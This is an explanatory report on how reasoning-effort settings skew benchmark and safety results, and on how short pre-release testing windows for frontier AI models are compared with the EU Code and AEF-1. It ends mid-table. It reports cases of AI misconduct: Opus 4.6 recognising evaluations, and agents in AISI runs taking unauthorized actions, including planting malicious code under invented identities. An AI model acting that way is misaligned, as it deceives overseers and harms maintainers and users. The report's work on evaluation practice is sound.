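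The same effort level doesn't mean the same amount of work in every model. For example, Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5. By default, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 run at medium effort, while the other Claude models run at high. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5 at their default settings therefore means comparing a flagship at high effort with a mid-tier model at medium.

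OpenAI has added reasoning-effort levels over time. Docker's developer guide *Thinking / Reasoning* lists low, medium and high for early reasoning models such as o1. GPT-5.2 added xhigh, and GPT-5.6 added max and "none", which turns reasoning off. OpenAI also sells parallel computation as a separate product, GPT-5.5 Pro. Google let users set a thinking budget in tokens for Gemini 2.5, then introduced named thinking levels with Gemini 3.

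Haiku 4.5 also had a thinking budget instead of effort levels, and the budget varied between the benchmarks published at launch. According to Dataconomy (2025), Anthropic allowed up to 128,000 tokens of thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench score averaged six runs without thinking and five with a 32,000-token budget, so it doesn't show how the model performs at either setting.

### Haiku 5.5 at its lowest and highest settings

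Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with effort levels. OSWorld 2.1 tests how well an agent operates a real computer on long tasks, and GDPval-AA rates professional work from 44 occupations. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 gives results for both tests by effort level in *Claude新Haiku发布！...* (2026).

| Model and setting | OSWorld 2.1 | Cost per task | GDPval-AA rating | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
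| Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | $1.45 | 735 | $0.24 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 42.0% | $0.07 | 1125 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 72.4% | $0.61 | 1620 | $0.87 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives the same two ratings, 735 and 1620. Riley also reports the 72.4% from Anthropic's benchmarks and says it covers only the offline part of OSWorld. The scores at low effort and the costs per task come from 量子位. Anthropic's headline scores for Haiku 5.5 therefore come from the highest setting, although most people will run the model at medium.

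On OSWorld, the effort setting matters about as much as the choice of model. Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at low effort adds 26.3 percentage points, and raising the effort from low to max adds another 30.4. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's model at the same token price, scored 48.9%. Haiku 5.5 would trail it at low effort but leads it by more than 23 points at max.

Three attempts at low effort would cost $0.21, about a third of the price of one at max. With p = 0.42, the formula gives an 80% chance of at least one success, higher than the score at max, but this estimate is almost certainly too high because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 4% of the time on the rest, an average of 42%. Three attempts would then solve 99% of the first half and 12% of the second, or 55% overall. Choosing the right attempt is also harder in computer use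 than in mathematics, since an agent that has sent the wrong email can't take it back.

### Separating extra work from a better model

To find out how much of an improvement comes from extra work, compare the two models in three ways:

1. At each model's highest setting. This gives the full difference in ability.
2. At equal cost per task. This shows what a customer gets for the same money, including any price cut.
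3. At equal numbers of tokens. This removes the effect of one model simply writing more.

The first and third comparisons split the total gain into two parts:

total gain = (new model at the old model's token count − old model) + (new model at its highest setting − new model at the old model's token count)

The first bracket is what remains when both models do the same amount of work, and the second is the gain from working longer.

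The total gain on OSWorld from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is 56.7 points. The gain at equal cost is at least as large, because even at its highest effort setting, Haiku 5.5 costs less than half as much per task as Haiku 4.5.

Prices allow an estimate of how the two models compare at equal token use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the new model costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 if the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. A million tokens then cost $0.10 as input and $0.50 as output. For longer prompts, Haiku 5.5 costs half as much as Haiku 4.5. At Haiku 4.5's prices, a task run on Haiku 5.5 at low effort would have cost between $0.14 and $0.70, compared with $1.45 on Haiku 4.5. So Haiku 5.5 at low effort used at most about half as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, and it still scored 26.3 points higher.

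| Comparison on OSWorld 2.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest setting | 15.7% | 72.4% | 56.7 |
| Equal cost | 15.7% | at least 72.4% | at least 56.7 |
| Equal tokens | 15.7% | at least 42.0% | at least 26.3 |

Working longer can thus explain at most 30.4 of the 56.7 points, or 54%. It would explain none of the gain if most of the prompts were long, because the highest setting would then have used slightly fewer tokens than Haiku 4.5.

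Training does not account for all of the gain that remains when the models use equal numbers of tokens. 量子位 notes that Anthropic also replaced the tool Haiku uses to operate a computer, and a better tool can save an agent many mistakes. The gains from training and run-time reasoning also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well. Haiku 4.5 could also think at length, but it cost the most per task and scored the lowest.

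### Does effort explain how mid-tier models match flagships?

The Haiku comparison covers successive versions of a cheap model. The best available evidence on a mid-tier model and its flagship comes from GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within a point of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The average task cost 4.5 times as much on Astra as on GPT-6.1 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Sol kept GPT-6 Sol's token prices, which were a fifth of Astra's, it used only about 10% more tokens per task than Astra. Longer reasoning would then explain little of why the scores were so close.

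Effort mattered more for Sonnet 5, which matched Opus 4.8 on some tasks when it ran at high effort. But effort does not fully explain Sonnet 5's gain over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic plotted the models' scores at different effort levels on BrowseComp and OSWorld-Verified and called Sonnet 5 "a strict improvement" over its predecessor. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5, an earlier flagship, outperformed its predecessor with fewer tokens and at a third of the price per token.

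Most published comparisons allow both models a high effort setting. OpenAI's table for Fable 5 and Opus 5, for example, uses each model's best score at any effort level. In such a table, extra reasoning effort can bring the cheaper model level with the flagship only if it raises the cheaper model's score more. Comparing the cheaper model at maximum effort with the flagship at its default would make catch-up look faster than it is.

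### How cheaper tokens can make a task more expensive

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs many of them. On GDPval-AA, Haiku 5.5 at max effort costs $0.87 a task, compared with $0.24 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5's tokens cost between a tenth and half as much, so it must have used at least seven times as many.

Part of the increase comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic states that the same text produces about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, and Willison measured about 25% more on one long prompt. The rest presumably comes from longer reasoning and extra steps.

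Customers can save money by running Haiku 5.5 at low effort, where it costs about a cent per task on GDPval-AA and still rates 390 points above Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's claim that Haiku 5.5 costs around 75% less to run on average is consistent with the results at both settings, since few customers will run every task at maximum effort.

Anthropic also advises customers who want to save money to consider a strong model at lower effort before switching to a smaller one, because the strong model may need fewer steps and corrections. Anthropic earns more per token from its larger models, so customers have reason to check this on their own tasks. If it holds, running a flagship at low effort is sometimes the cheapest way to get its ability, so the delay until a mid-tier model matches it matters less for misuse.

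### What this means for safety tests

A safety result applies only to the settings the testers used. Haiku 5.5 has five effort levels, and developers can turn its thinking off at the lowest three, so the same weights can run in eight configurations, not counting tools or repeated attempts. A test at low effort can miss abilities that any customer can get by changing one setting.

NeuronFeed reports that GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses parallel computation on each answer. OpenAI ran most of its safety tests only on GPT-5.5. According to the website 4o4-ai, the system card describes these results as "strong proxies" for Pro. OpenAI tested Pro separately "in certain cases", where the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

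This is a sensible way to save time when testers have only a few weeks, but it requires OpenAI to judge where the extra computation matters before measuring its effect. The formula for repeated attempts gives some guidance. In hacking, an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works, so a 10% success rate could rise towards 65% with ten attempts. Repeated attempts help less with laboratory protocols if the user can't tell right from wrong, and a wrong protocol may look as convincing as a right one. Single-attempt results are therefore a weaker proxy for hacking than for biology advice.

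When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the model could complete hacking tasks more than three times as long. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured, so a tester who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model by that much. This result covers one model and one kind of task, and the effect could be smaller for other dangerous abilities.

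Effort could also affect how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tool calls, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once is about 1% in a task with 100 calls and 9.5% in a task with 1,000. The full formula applies here because a harmful call causes harm without anyone having to pick it out from the other calls.

The highest publicly available setting is the natural starting point for tests of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic recommends max for measuring the best a model can do. Since scores sometimes fall at max, testers should also run the next level down and report the better result. They also need to set a generous limit on total output, including thinking, because a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning fails the task, and the failure looks like a lack of ability. Tests of everyday behaviour should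 include the default setting, because most people use it.

A useful report gives the effort level, token limit, tools, number of attempts and method of choosing between them. The last two matter even for a model without a Pro version, because customers can run parallel attempts themselves or combine models. 量子位 reports that Devin, Cognition's coding agent, scored 66.2% on FrontierCode with Opus 5.5 in charge and Haiku 5.5 handling smaller tasks, more than either model alone. If a developer later adds a higher setting or a parallel mode to the same weights, the earlier results don't cover the new option.

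## Counting the days testers had, against the days that rules and standards name

Outside testers often get about one working week with a new frontier model before its release. Ten testing windows with published lengths, from September 2024 to April 2026, ranged from three working days to about three weeks and did not get steadily shorter. All ten were shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice gives as an example of sufficient time. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to some models for up to 30 days, but companies can decline.

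### What to count

Public documents rarely give a complete account of a tester's time with a model, and the number of days depends on what is counted. SecureBio, an organization that evaluates models' abilities in biology, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The tests spanned eight days and began 21 days before the release.

| What to establish | Meaning | SecureBio and GPT-5.5 |
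| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar gap | Days from first access to public release | 21 |
| Days of access | Days on which the tester could use the model | At least 8 |
| Working days of testing | Weekdays on which the tester could work on it | 6 |
| Version | Early checkpoint or final model | Two checkpoints |

Reconstructing a testing window starts with the release date. The system card's section on external testing often gives the date of first access or a number of days, and the tester's own report may give the date of the last tests. The window's length in working days is the number of weekdays that aren't public holidays. Copying the exact wording helps, because "was given access", "testing lasted" and "the work spanned" refer to different periods.

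The calendar gap is usually the easiest figure to find, but it overstates the testing time if the tester stops before the release. The days left over can still be useful. SecureBio finished two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, which gave OpenAI time to act on the results. A tester who works until the day before a launch may have less influence, even with more days to test.

Developers and testers often don't say whether the testing times they publish include weekends. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives METR's testing time as 15 days, while METR's own report gives three weeks. These figures match if OpenAI counted only working days. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that its tests began on 13 November 2025 and lasted 8 days. Eight working days would have ended on 24 November, the day of the launch, so the institute probably meant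 calendar days, which would include six working days.

The version tested matters because developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, the final model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and mentioned being tested somewhat more often, but its behavior in sabotage tests had not changed significantly. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final model too, a kind of follow-up that makes an early test much more useful.

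A longer testing window gives the model more time to change before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the released one. Testers who start early therefore also need a little time with the release candidate.

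### The published windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), lists the lengths of testing periods that developers and testers have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. The first ten rows below are based on that list, with approximate working days added. The last two rows cover models released since May 2026.

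| Model and release date | Tester | Published length | Working days | Version tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | Not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work | 5 | Not given |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 15 | Not given |
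| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | First checkpoint on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | 5 at most | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | First checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Early snapshot |
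| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Two checkpoints |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | AISI | "A brief initial testing window" | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | AISI | No access before release | 0 | None |

Anthropic's system cards confirm AISI's figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The METR and SecureBio figures come only from the list's quotations, so they are worth checking in the original reports before using them for a decision.

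The list contains at least one mistake. It credits "Stein et al." with the finding that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5, but the sentence comes from a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, whose main text gives one week for the same model. AISI received the model on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, so AISI had at most seven calendar days, or five working days. The difference between "a week" and "less than a week" is unimportant here, but the wrong attribution is a reason to check the other entries.

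Two of METR's windows also include work other than running tests. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and shared preliminary findings ten days later, so part of the two weeks may have gone into analysis or writing. It shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August, 22 days after first access and six days before the release.

Each row describes a single tester, because most of these models had several and one figure per model would hide the differences between them. According to miclchen, the American government's center, then called CAISI, had one week to test Opus 4.6, compared with AISI's three working days. CAISI also had one week for Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing multiple checkpoints with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and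 so not an independent tester.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on Monday, 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo received the first checkpoint and ten days after it received the second, but Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter.

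In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so the good results revealed little about its behavior in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. In a joint summary for the system card, Apollo and Anthropic wrote that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

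AISI took three working days to test whether the same model would try to sabotage AI safety research, and found no attempts. It had tested Opus 4.5 for the same behavior in November, using software it had built to make the scenarios resemble real coding work. AISI probably finished so quickly because it had done much of the work in advance, whereas Apollo would have needed new experiments.

AISI's results still don't fully resolve Apollo's concern. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But it was better at recognizing tests when AISI asked it directly, identifying a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. AISI acknowledged that this complicates its findings and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

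The lack of an assessment from Apollo did not delay the launch. Anthropic had done its own alignment assessment and published Apollo's reasons for withholding one, which is better than not mentioning the attempt. The system card also has a subsection headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", so the company's own testers were evidently short of time.

### A scatter rather than a steady fall

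The trend test used for the catch-up delays, applied to the ten windows of known length, compares each window with every later one. The later window was longer in 19 of the 45 comparisons, shorter in 18 and equal in 8, counting o3's window as three weeks. The median window is between five and six working days.

If the series starts at o3 instead, the later window was shorter in 15 of 21 comparisons and longer in four. But o3 and GPT-5 had the longest windows in the table, so a series that starts there is almost certain to fall. The testers also changed. METR supplied the first five windows, while four of the last five involve AISI or SecureBio. METR's windows went from one week in 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks in mid-2025 and two in November. AISI had at most five working days with Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

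The windows also differ by company. All four Anthropic windows are about a week or less, while OpenAI's range from one week to three. The three longest windows in the table were for METR's tests of OpenAI models. Most periods have only one or two windows per tester and company, too few to separate a general trend from these differences.

There is some evidence of much longer testing before September 2024. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. For GPT-4o, red teamers had access to snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. However, the GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures cover a large group's whole testing period, and an individual tester may have had much less time, so they can't be added to the table as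 windows of 200 or 70 days.

Developers also choose what to disclose. Miclchen's list includes only models with a stated or approximate testing time, and many other models had outside tests of unpublished length. Those tests could have been shorter than the listed ones, if companies prefer not to publish embarrassing figures, or longer, because testers have most reason to mention how much time they had when it limited their work.

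Cases with no access at all are especially easy to miss. AISI had no testing window for Mythos 5.1, so a list of durations would omit it. If such cases became more common, the average published window could stay the same while outside testing declined. A better record would list every tester that had worked on a company's previous model and enter zero days for any that had no access to the new one.

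### What testers and developers report

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers of o3 would have less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods. METR had two to three weeks with o3, which is consistent with the newspaper's report because different testers can have different access. OpenAI's answer is plausible for fixed sets of questions, which a program can run and mark. Automation helps less when testers first have to design new experiments, as Apollo did for Opus 4.6.

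Testers made similar complaints in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. These testers are unnamed and have an interest in better access, but their accounts are worth taking seriously because the published figures for testing time stop in April 2026, and the few later mentions give no number.

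The same testers said that several of them often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. If four testers share a connection equally for eight days and the cap is what limits their work, each gets as much use of the model as a single tester with sole access would get in two days. A system card that gives only the eight days makes each tester's access look four times as large as it was, so it should also give the usage cap and the number of testers sharing it.

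Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said. A tester that depends on a company for its next assignment may hesitate to complain in public or refuse an assessment, which makes Apollo's refusal more informative. Written agreements could help, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights so that a developer can't restrict a review once it has started.

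### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said whether AISI would receive the model later.

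The decision broke with earlier practice. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and had used their findings to improve its safeguards. AISI had also tested Mythos 5, the previous version. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before the first customers use the model.

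Weeks before Mythos 5.1 was released, AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 earlier test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had turned internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off for the tests. In response, Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

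This could be why AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, but Ticong leaves the reason open. The incident could also be a reason to give it access, since a tester that has found serious misbehavior in one version is a natural choice to check the next. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The company cautioned that this test does not predict behavior in real use.

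Only selected organizations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1, which limits the immediate harm from missing such a test. But the public version, Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model, so it could also tend to take unauthorized actions.

### The 20 business days in Europe and in AEF-1

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code fully assesses the model's risks, including by running model evaluations.

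Appendix 3.4 requires enough time to design or adapt the evaluations, fix errors in them, run them and analyze the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Because this is an example, a shorter window does not automatically break the Code, and a new or difficult method could need longer.

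The softer wording on testing time is probably deliberate, because the drafters set firm deadlines elsewhere. For example, a company must confirm its safety framework, the document describing how it manages risk, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

Appendix 3.4 applies first to the company's own evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 extends it to independent external evaluators, who are also entitled to adequate access, information and resources. The company can do without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed an assessment, which could cover some mid-tier models. It can also do without them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In that case, it has to take into account the extra uncertainty from having no external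 test.

The text leaves some room for interpretation because it does not require the 20 days to come immediately before release or be spent entirely on the final model. A company could give an evaluator an early checkpoint, continue training, and then allow a few days for repeat tests. The Code also provides for lighter tests during development, which don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

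The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, uses the same number with different conditions. According to AEF-1, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation for "substantially novel systems". The word "often" allows exceptions, and a mid-tier model that closely resembles an earlier flagship may not be substantially novel. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the first version of AEF-1, updated on 4 December 2025, and credits it to Conrad Stosz and colleagues.

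The two documents give the same number, but they are not fully independent evidence for it. The Code came first, and people who work in evaluation helped to write AEF-1. One of them is named Michael Chen, presumably the same person who compiled the list of windows. Evaluators benefit from longer access, but they also know how long their work takes. Charnock and colleagues give a practical reason for the number. They say that in one to three weeks, testers can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests.

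Of the suggested 20 business days, AISI had 15% for Opus 4.6, SecureBio had 30% for GPT-5.5 and METR had 75% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is based on the length of METR's evaluation, about three weeks. METR first got access 28 days before the release, a period with exactly 20 business days, but it's unclear whether the access lasted until launch day.

These comparisons don't prove that a company broke the Code. The first four windows in the table predate its publication in July 2025. A company's own team may have had 20 days while an outside tester had three, and another outside tester may have had a longer, unpublished window. To check compliance, a regulator would need the dates for every evaluation team and the reason for any exemption.

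### Up to 30 days in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could offer the federal government early access to some models. The access lasts "up to 30 days", so a company could offer five days and still comply. The order also bars using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

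The 30 days end at the planned release to "other trusted partners", who may receive the model before the public. If a company releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the government could see it well over 30 days before general access. If a company has no trusted-partner stage, the order is unclear about how to count the days.

Access applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates through a classified process that measures hacking ability. Concern about biological weapons alone would not qualify a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the same official sets and applies the threshold, with no outside body to catch errors.

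An earlier draft set a higher limit of up to 90 days, TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. Little else seems to have changed after that date, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

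Outsiders can't easily check how the framework works in practice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the government would show the completed framework only to participating companies. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. If a company gives the American government the first look at a model and other partners have to wait, the UK's AISI may receive it too late to test it before release.

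A full 30 days would be long enough to satisfy the European example, because any 30 consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, less any holidays. But American agencies would use those days to test for hacking ability, and an independent evaluator looking for misalignment would need its own access. If the company gave the government 30 days and then gave the evaluator 20 business days, the two windows would take 58 days, compared with about a month if they ran at the same time.

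### State laws

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Frontier AI companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies report (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Illinois also requires an annual third-party audit under section 10(d) of SB 315, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

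These provisions concern publication, incident reports and audits, and none sets a number of days for testing a model. Lawyers advising a company should still check the current text of each law and any regulations made under it. If a company included a minimum testing period in its published safety framework, outsiders could at least compare it with the time the company actually allows.

An annual audit would also have to cover many releases at once, because Anthropic released at least nine models in the first nine months of 2026. Auditors could check whether the company had given testers the time it promised, but usually only after the models were on sale.

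### Fitting 20 business days between releases

Twenty business days take 28 calendar days if there are no holidays. ARK Invest put the median gap between OpenAI's releases in early 2026 at 49 days, so a full testing window would take up 57% of it. If OpenAI finished testing one model before starting on the next, it would have 21 days between windows. This is feasible for a single line of models if the next one is ready for outside testers three weeks after the last release.

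Mid-tier models leave less time for testing. Sonnet 5 followed Opus 4.8 after 33 days, so its testers would have needed access five days after the Opus launch. If the delay were more than five days shorter, testing of the mid-tier model would have to begin before the flagship went on sale.

| Interval | Days | Latest start of a 28-day window for the second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median gap between OpenAI releases, early 2026 | 49 | 21 days after the first release |
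| Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 | 33 | 5 days after the first release |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 days before the first release |
| Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 22 days before the first release |

If testers had been given 28 days before each of Anthropic's launches in the autumn of 2026, the window would have opened on 25 August for Opus 5.5, 31 August for Sonnet 5.5 and 9 September for Haiku 5.5. An evaluator covering all three would have been testing them at the same time from 9 September until Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic would also have needed nearly finished versions of all three by early September.

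A search for evaluators could add to the delay. If a company kept a public call open for 20 business days and then gave the chosen evaluator another 20, the process would take 56 calendar days, a week more than OpenAI's median gap. Companies can avoid this by using the same evaluators repeatedly or by searching while a model is still in training.

The work adds up for evaluators who cover the whole industry, since Segreto's count for the first half of 2026 comes to a new flagship about every eight days. The average number of tests running at once is the length of a window divided by the time between releases:

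tests running at once = 28 ÷ 8 = 3.5

An evaluator that gave each of these flagships 20 business days would therefore need three or four teams working in parallel, before counting any mid-tier models. A single team could spend about eight calendar days on each model, close to the median window in the table. Longer access would help an evaluator with one team only if it also had more staff, tested fewer models or reused more of its earlier work.

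## Choosing which safety tests fit in the days available

Five working days are enough for fixed question sets, a few simulated break-ins and one attempt at each long task, if the testers have prepared everything beforehand. Ten days allow one thorough round of automated tests, and twenty leave time to repeat that round on the final model and build something new. An uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, takes months, too long for any of these windows. Sharing access with other testers can set a team back as much as losing half the window.

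### What each kind of test needs

In the table, "est." marks an estimate. The other figures come from published evaluations or descriptions of current practice.

| Test | Working days | People | Computation | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated question sets | 1 to 5 | 1 or 2 engineers (est.) | Low | Ordinary connection, plus a version that rarely refuses |
| Long agent tasks | 5 to 10 or more | Engineers and several reviewers | About 1,000 runs | Long runs and visible reasoning |
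| Hacking ranges | 3 to 10 (est.) | Security specialists | 100 million tokens per attempt | Safeguards off, sealed network |
| Expert red-teaming | 2 to 10 | Specialists in the danger | Low | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Automated behavior audit | 2 to 5 (est.) | Engineers and reviewers | About 3,200 sessions | Control of the model's instructions and tools |
| Study of the model's internals | 5 to 10 (est.) | Interpretability researchers | Moderate (est.) | The model's internal activity |
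| Uplift trial | About 40, plus analysis | 153 novices in one trial | Low | Weeks of use without safety classifiers |

Question sets are the quickest tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among AI developers, estimates that comparing a model with an earlier one takes days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to building a weapon takes a few days to a couple of weeks, because experts have to review the answers.

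Testing a model on long agent tasks takes longer than just running the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect the new model, try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose the software that gives it tools. They then run every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the results for cheating. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

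Checkpoint changes and possible bugs can use up testing time, as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, three days after the first. It learned on 11 November that the second was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results. Its report uses only data collected after that warning, apart from a few results labeled as coming from the early checkpoint. If METR's access had been limited to five working days from 7 November, it would have had one day left to start again.

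Anthropic reports that AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on three hacking ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. Opus 5 completed one range in eight of ten attempts and reached step 22 of 23 on another. AISI thought a higher token limit would probably have improved its performance. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost about $1,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, ignoring discounts for repeated text and the higher price of output.

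In a behavior audit, one AI model invents a situation and plays the user, while another scores how the tested model behaves. Anthropic uses about 1,600 scenarios and runs each twice. Anthropic also studied Opus 5's internals, mostly on an early snapshot, with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. An outside tester with only ordinary access to the model can't study its internals this way, however many days it has.

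### A schedule for 5, 10 and 20 working days

The running time of an automated test is:

hours = tasks × attempts × hours per attempt ÷ runs at once

This example assumes that the developer allows 160 runs at once and that four testers share them equally, so each gets 40. In the next table, the numbers of agent tasks, ranges and audit sessions, and the six attempts per agent task, come from the evaluations above. The ten attempts per range match the number AISI used for one of its ranges. The size of the question set and all the durations are assumed.

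| Test | Tasks × attempts × hours | Total running hours | With 40 runs at once | With 160 runs at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question sets | 3,000 × 10 × 1/60 | 500 | 12.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Long agent tasks | 170 × 6 × 4 | 4,080 | 102 hours | 25.5 hours |
| Hacking ranges | 3 × 10 × 20 | 600 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| Behavior audit | 3,200 × 1 × 0.5 | 1,600 | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Full round | | 6,780 | 169.5 hours | 42 hours |

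With 160 runs at once, the agent tasks take about a day, which matches METR's theoretical figure. A single range attempt still takes 20 hours however many runs the developer allows at once, so the ranges have to run alongside other tests.

If the developer limits tokens per minute instead, the number of tests that can run at once is that limit divided by the tokens one run uses per minute. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. Spread over four hours, that is about 133,000 tokens a minute, so 40 simultaneous runs would need a limit of about 5.3 million tokens a minute.

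We also assume that set-up takes the first working day, that reviewing and writing take the last two, and that four experts spend the working days in between on red-teaming. Programs can run day and night during that period, including weekends.

| Window | Hours for running tests | Full rounds with 40 runs at once | Full rounds with 160 | Red-teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
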